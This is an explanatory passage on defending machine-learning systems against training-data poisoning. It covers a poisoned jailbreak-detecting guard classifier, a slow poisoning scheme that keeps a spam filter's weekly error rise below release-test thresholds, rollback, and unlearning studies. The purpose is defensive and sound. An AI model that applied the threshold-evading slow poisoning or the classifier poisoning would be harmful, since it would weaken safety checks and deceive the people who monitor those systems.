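- **A more resistant model.** When a model trained to ignore hidden instructions wrote the variants, false alarms on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. The attackers used fixed, handwritten templates, however, and the researchers expect adaptive attacks to do better.

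A defender should count poisoned examples after any step that multiplies examples, because capping submissions alone doesn't limit what the classifier learns. The pipeline checked that each submission was a real jailbreak, and the poisoned submissions passed because they were. Checking each variant for harmful content before labeling it unsafe would be a more direct test, since the poisoned variants were harmless questions.

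Testing the new classifier on ordinary questions before release would reveal the general attack at once, but the attacker might still gain. If the defender holds back the new classifier, the old one stays in service and continues to miss the new jailbreaks.

The guard classifier shows that the realistic share of poison depends on the size of the pool and on what the pipeline does with each contribution, so it doesn't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues. Gboard has a billion installations, while this classifier learned from 900 jailbreaks, all by definition from people trying to get around the rules.

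### Release tests and slow poisoning

Before each release, the mail provider can compare the new filter with the one in service. It needs an evaluation set that the attacker can't influence:

1. Draw 10,000 messages at random from all incoming mail, not from user reports, because the attacker chooses what to report.
2. Have staff label the messages without seeing what users or the current filter decided.
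3. Store the set where the training pipeline can't read or change it, and don't publish it.
4. Replace part of it every month, so that it keeps up with changes in the mail.
5. Run the old and new filters on the same messages, and hold back the new one if it makes clearly more mistakes.

At 20 seconds per message, the first round of labeling takes about 56 hours. Buying labels from an outside service is cheaper, but the attacker may be able to corrupt them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, changed a few bytes in program files so that antivirus products mislabeled them. Malware detectors trained on those labels misclassified 92% of the chosen files, yet their scores on clean test data fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average. That attack was targeted, and a test of overall accuracy would have missed it.

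An error-generic attacker can pass the release test by working slowly. Suppose the filter has an error rate of 3%, and the provider blocks any release that raises it by more than 0.5 percentage points. The attacker raises it by 0.2 points a week, which means 20 extra mistakes on 10,000 test messages. If the old and new filters disagree on 200 messages, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 14 mistakes, so the provider has no good reason to suspect an attack. Every release passes, and after 26 weeks the error rate is 8.2%.

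Comparing each new filter with one from six months earlier would reveal the trend if the old filter still worked well, but filters normally get worse as spam changes. If the old filter's error on current mail has risen from 3% to 7%, the poisoned filter's error is only 1.2 points higher. If the old filter's error has risen to 9%, the poisoned filter looks like an improvement. The comparison therefore detects an attack only when the poison raises the error by more than retraining lowers it.

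The provider could also train a small control filter each week using only reports from staff and a few well-checked accounts. It would have less data and probably a higher error rate, but the attacker couldn't easily influence it. If the main filter's advantage over the control shrinks week after week, the main filter's extra data may be getting worse. The provider could also compare versions of the main filter trained with and without the newest week of reports, though this is no better than other single-week comparisons at finding slow poison.

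Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, without a reliable benchmark, a company whose model could reach 85% may believe that 80% is the best anyone can do.

A single accuracy figure can also hide damage to one group of messages, such as all mail from one company. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* gives an example in which a company is the victim in this way. Separate error rates by language, sender type and message type would show some of these cases.

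Releasing the new filter to 1% of customers first helps more with accidents than with attacks, because the provider would judge the trial partly by user complaints, which an attacker can send or withhold.

### Rollback and unlearning

If the provider finds poison after a release, the fastest response is to put an earlier filter back into service, which takes minutes. This requires the provider to have saved each week's filter with the exact training data, source records and settings. The earlier filter lacks everything learned since it was trained. In the slow attack, last week's filter is almost as bad as this week's, so the provider has to go back six months to find a good one.

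Going back also leaves the poison in the stored reports, so next Sunday's training would repeat the damage. The provider has to find the attacker's reports, delete them from every saved week and retrain. If it has kept a record of each report's source, it can delete everything from an account once it identifies the account as malicious.

The provider could try to find the accounts by working back from the errors. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes tracing one observed misclassification to the training examples responsible, then using logs to identify where they came from. *Delta-Influence* (2024) has a similar aim and uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a result. Both methods start from a known failure, which suits a backdoor or a targeted attack. Error-generic poison causes many different mistakes, and a filter makes some mistakes even without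 an attack, so it's less clear which ones to trace.

Even retraining may not be enough if the search misses some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports a case in which attackers altered 1% of a training set and the harm remained after the defender retrained without 80% of the altered examples. The remaining poison, 0.2% of the data, can be enough for a backdoor. General damage would probably shrink more than a backdoor's effect as poison is removed.

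Retraining a spam filter takes little computation, but retraining a large model can take weeks. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen examples from a finished model with much less work. Researchers developed it largely to comply with privacy laws that give people the right to have their data deleted, and many also proposed using it against poisoning.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples, which made the task easier, and limited it to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None removed every kind of poison tested.

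For error-generic poison, the results are better than the title suggests. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images with Gradient Canceling and compared test accuracy after ten passes through the remaining data:

| Poisoned images | Poisoned model | Continued training | SCRUB | Continued training, last layers only | Retrained without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
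| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 71.2% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 63.8% | 89.2% |

In continued training, the simplest method, the defender deletes the poisoned images and keeps training the damaged model on the rest. This recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy, and Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it as successful against this kind of attack. SCRUB, a more elaborate method, did slightly worse. Adjusting only the last layers left the model less accurate than before, and gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned images, reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing.

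The same continued training usually failed against targeted poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves the parameters farther than an equal number of ordinary examples would, so a small amount of further training isn't enough to move them back. It also moves them in directions that the clean data barely affect, so training on more of it doesn't correct the change. Error-generic damage is probably easier to repair because it raises the loss on clean examples, which continued training directly reduces.

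Later work hasn't overturned the general finding. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on 2,500 and 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, including images with flipped labels, and found that success varied considerably with the attack's type and setting. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved one method for cases where the defender has found only part of the poison. The change reduced the average loss of accuracy caused by unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%, but the work concerns backdoor triggers. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, still cites the 2024 result as evidence that existing methods often fail to remove the effects of poison.

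Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit carefully chosen data and later ask the pipeline's owner to delete it. The data makes some unlearning methods much slower, which wastes the owner's computing time without lowering the model's accuracy. An owner who promises quick deletion should therefore limit how much computation one contributor's request can cause.

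### What official guidance and law ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists data cleaning, robust training and performance monitoring as defenses against availability poisoning. Monitoring works best against a sudden attack on a model with a trustworthy test set. It is less effective against the slow attack on the spam filter, because each weekly measurement looks normal.

In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad published guidance on securing AI data. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, it tells organizations to verify the origin of data when they collect it and to check its quality. Caps, cleanup and testing by source all depend on verifying origin.

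The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. As *Envenenar la IA*, in the Spanish newspaper Segre, explains, Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires rigorous data governance, including checks on where data came from and how the provider collected it. Article 10 also requires the data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A strict filter that removes errors can also make the data less representative, as with the customers who write in a rare language.

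These high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A spam filter would probably not count as high-risk, so following this advice would be optional for its owner. The Act also doesn't set a poisoning rate that a system must withstand, so each provider has to decide how large an attack to prepare for.
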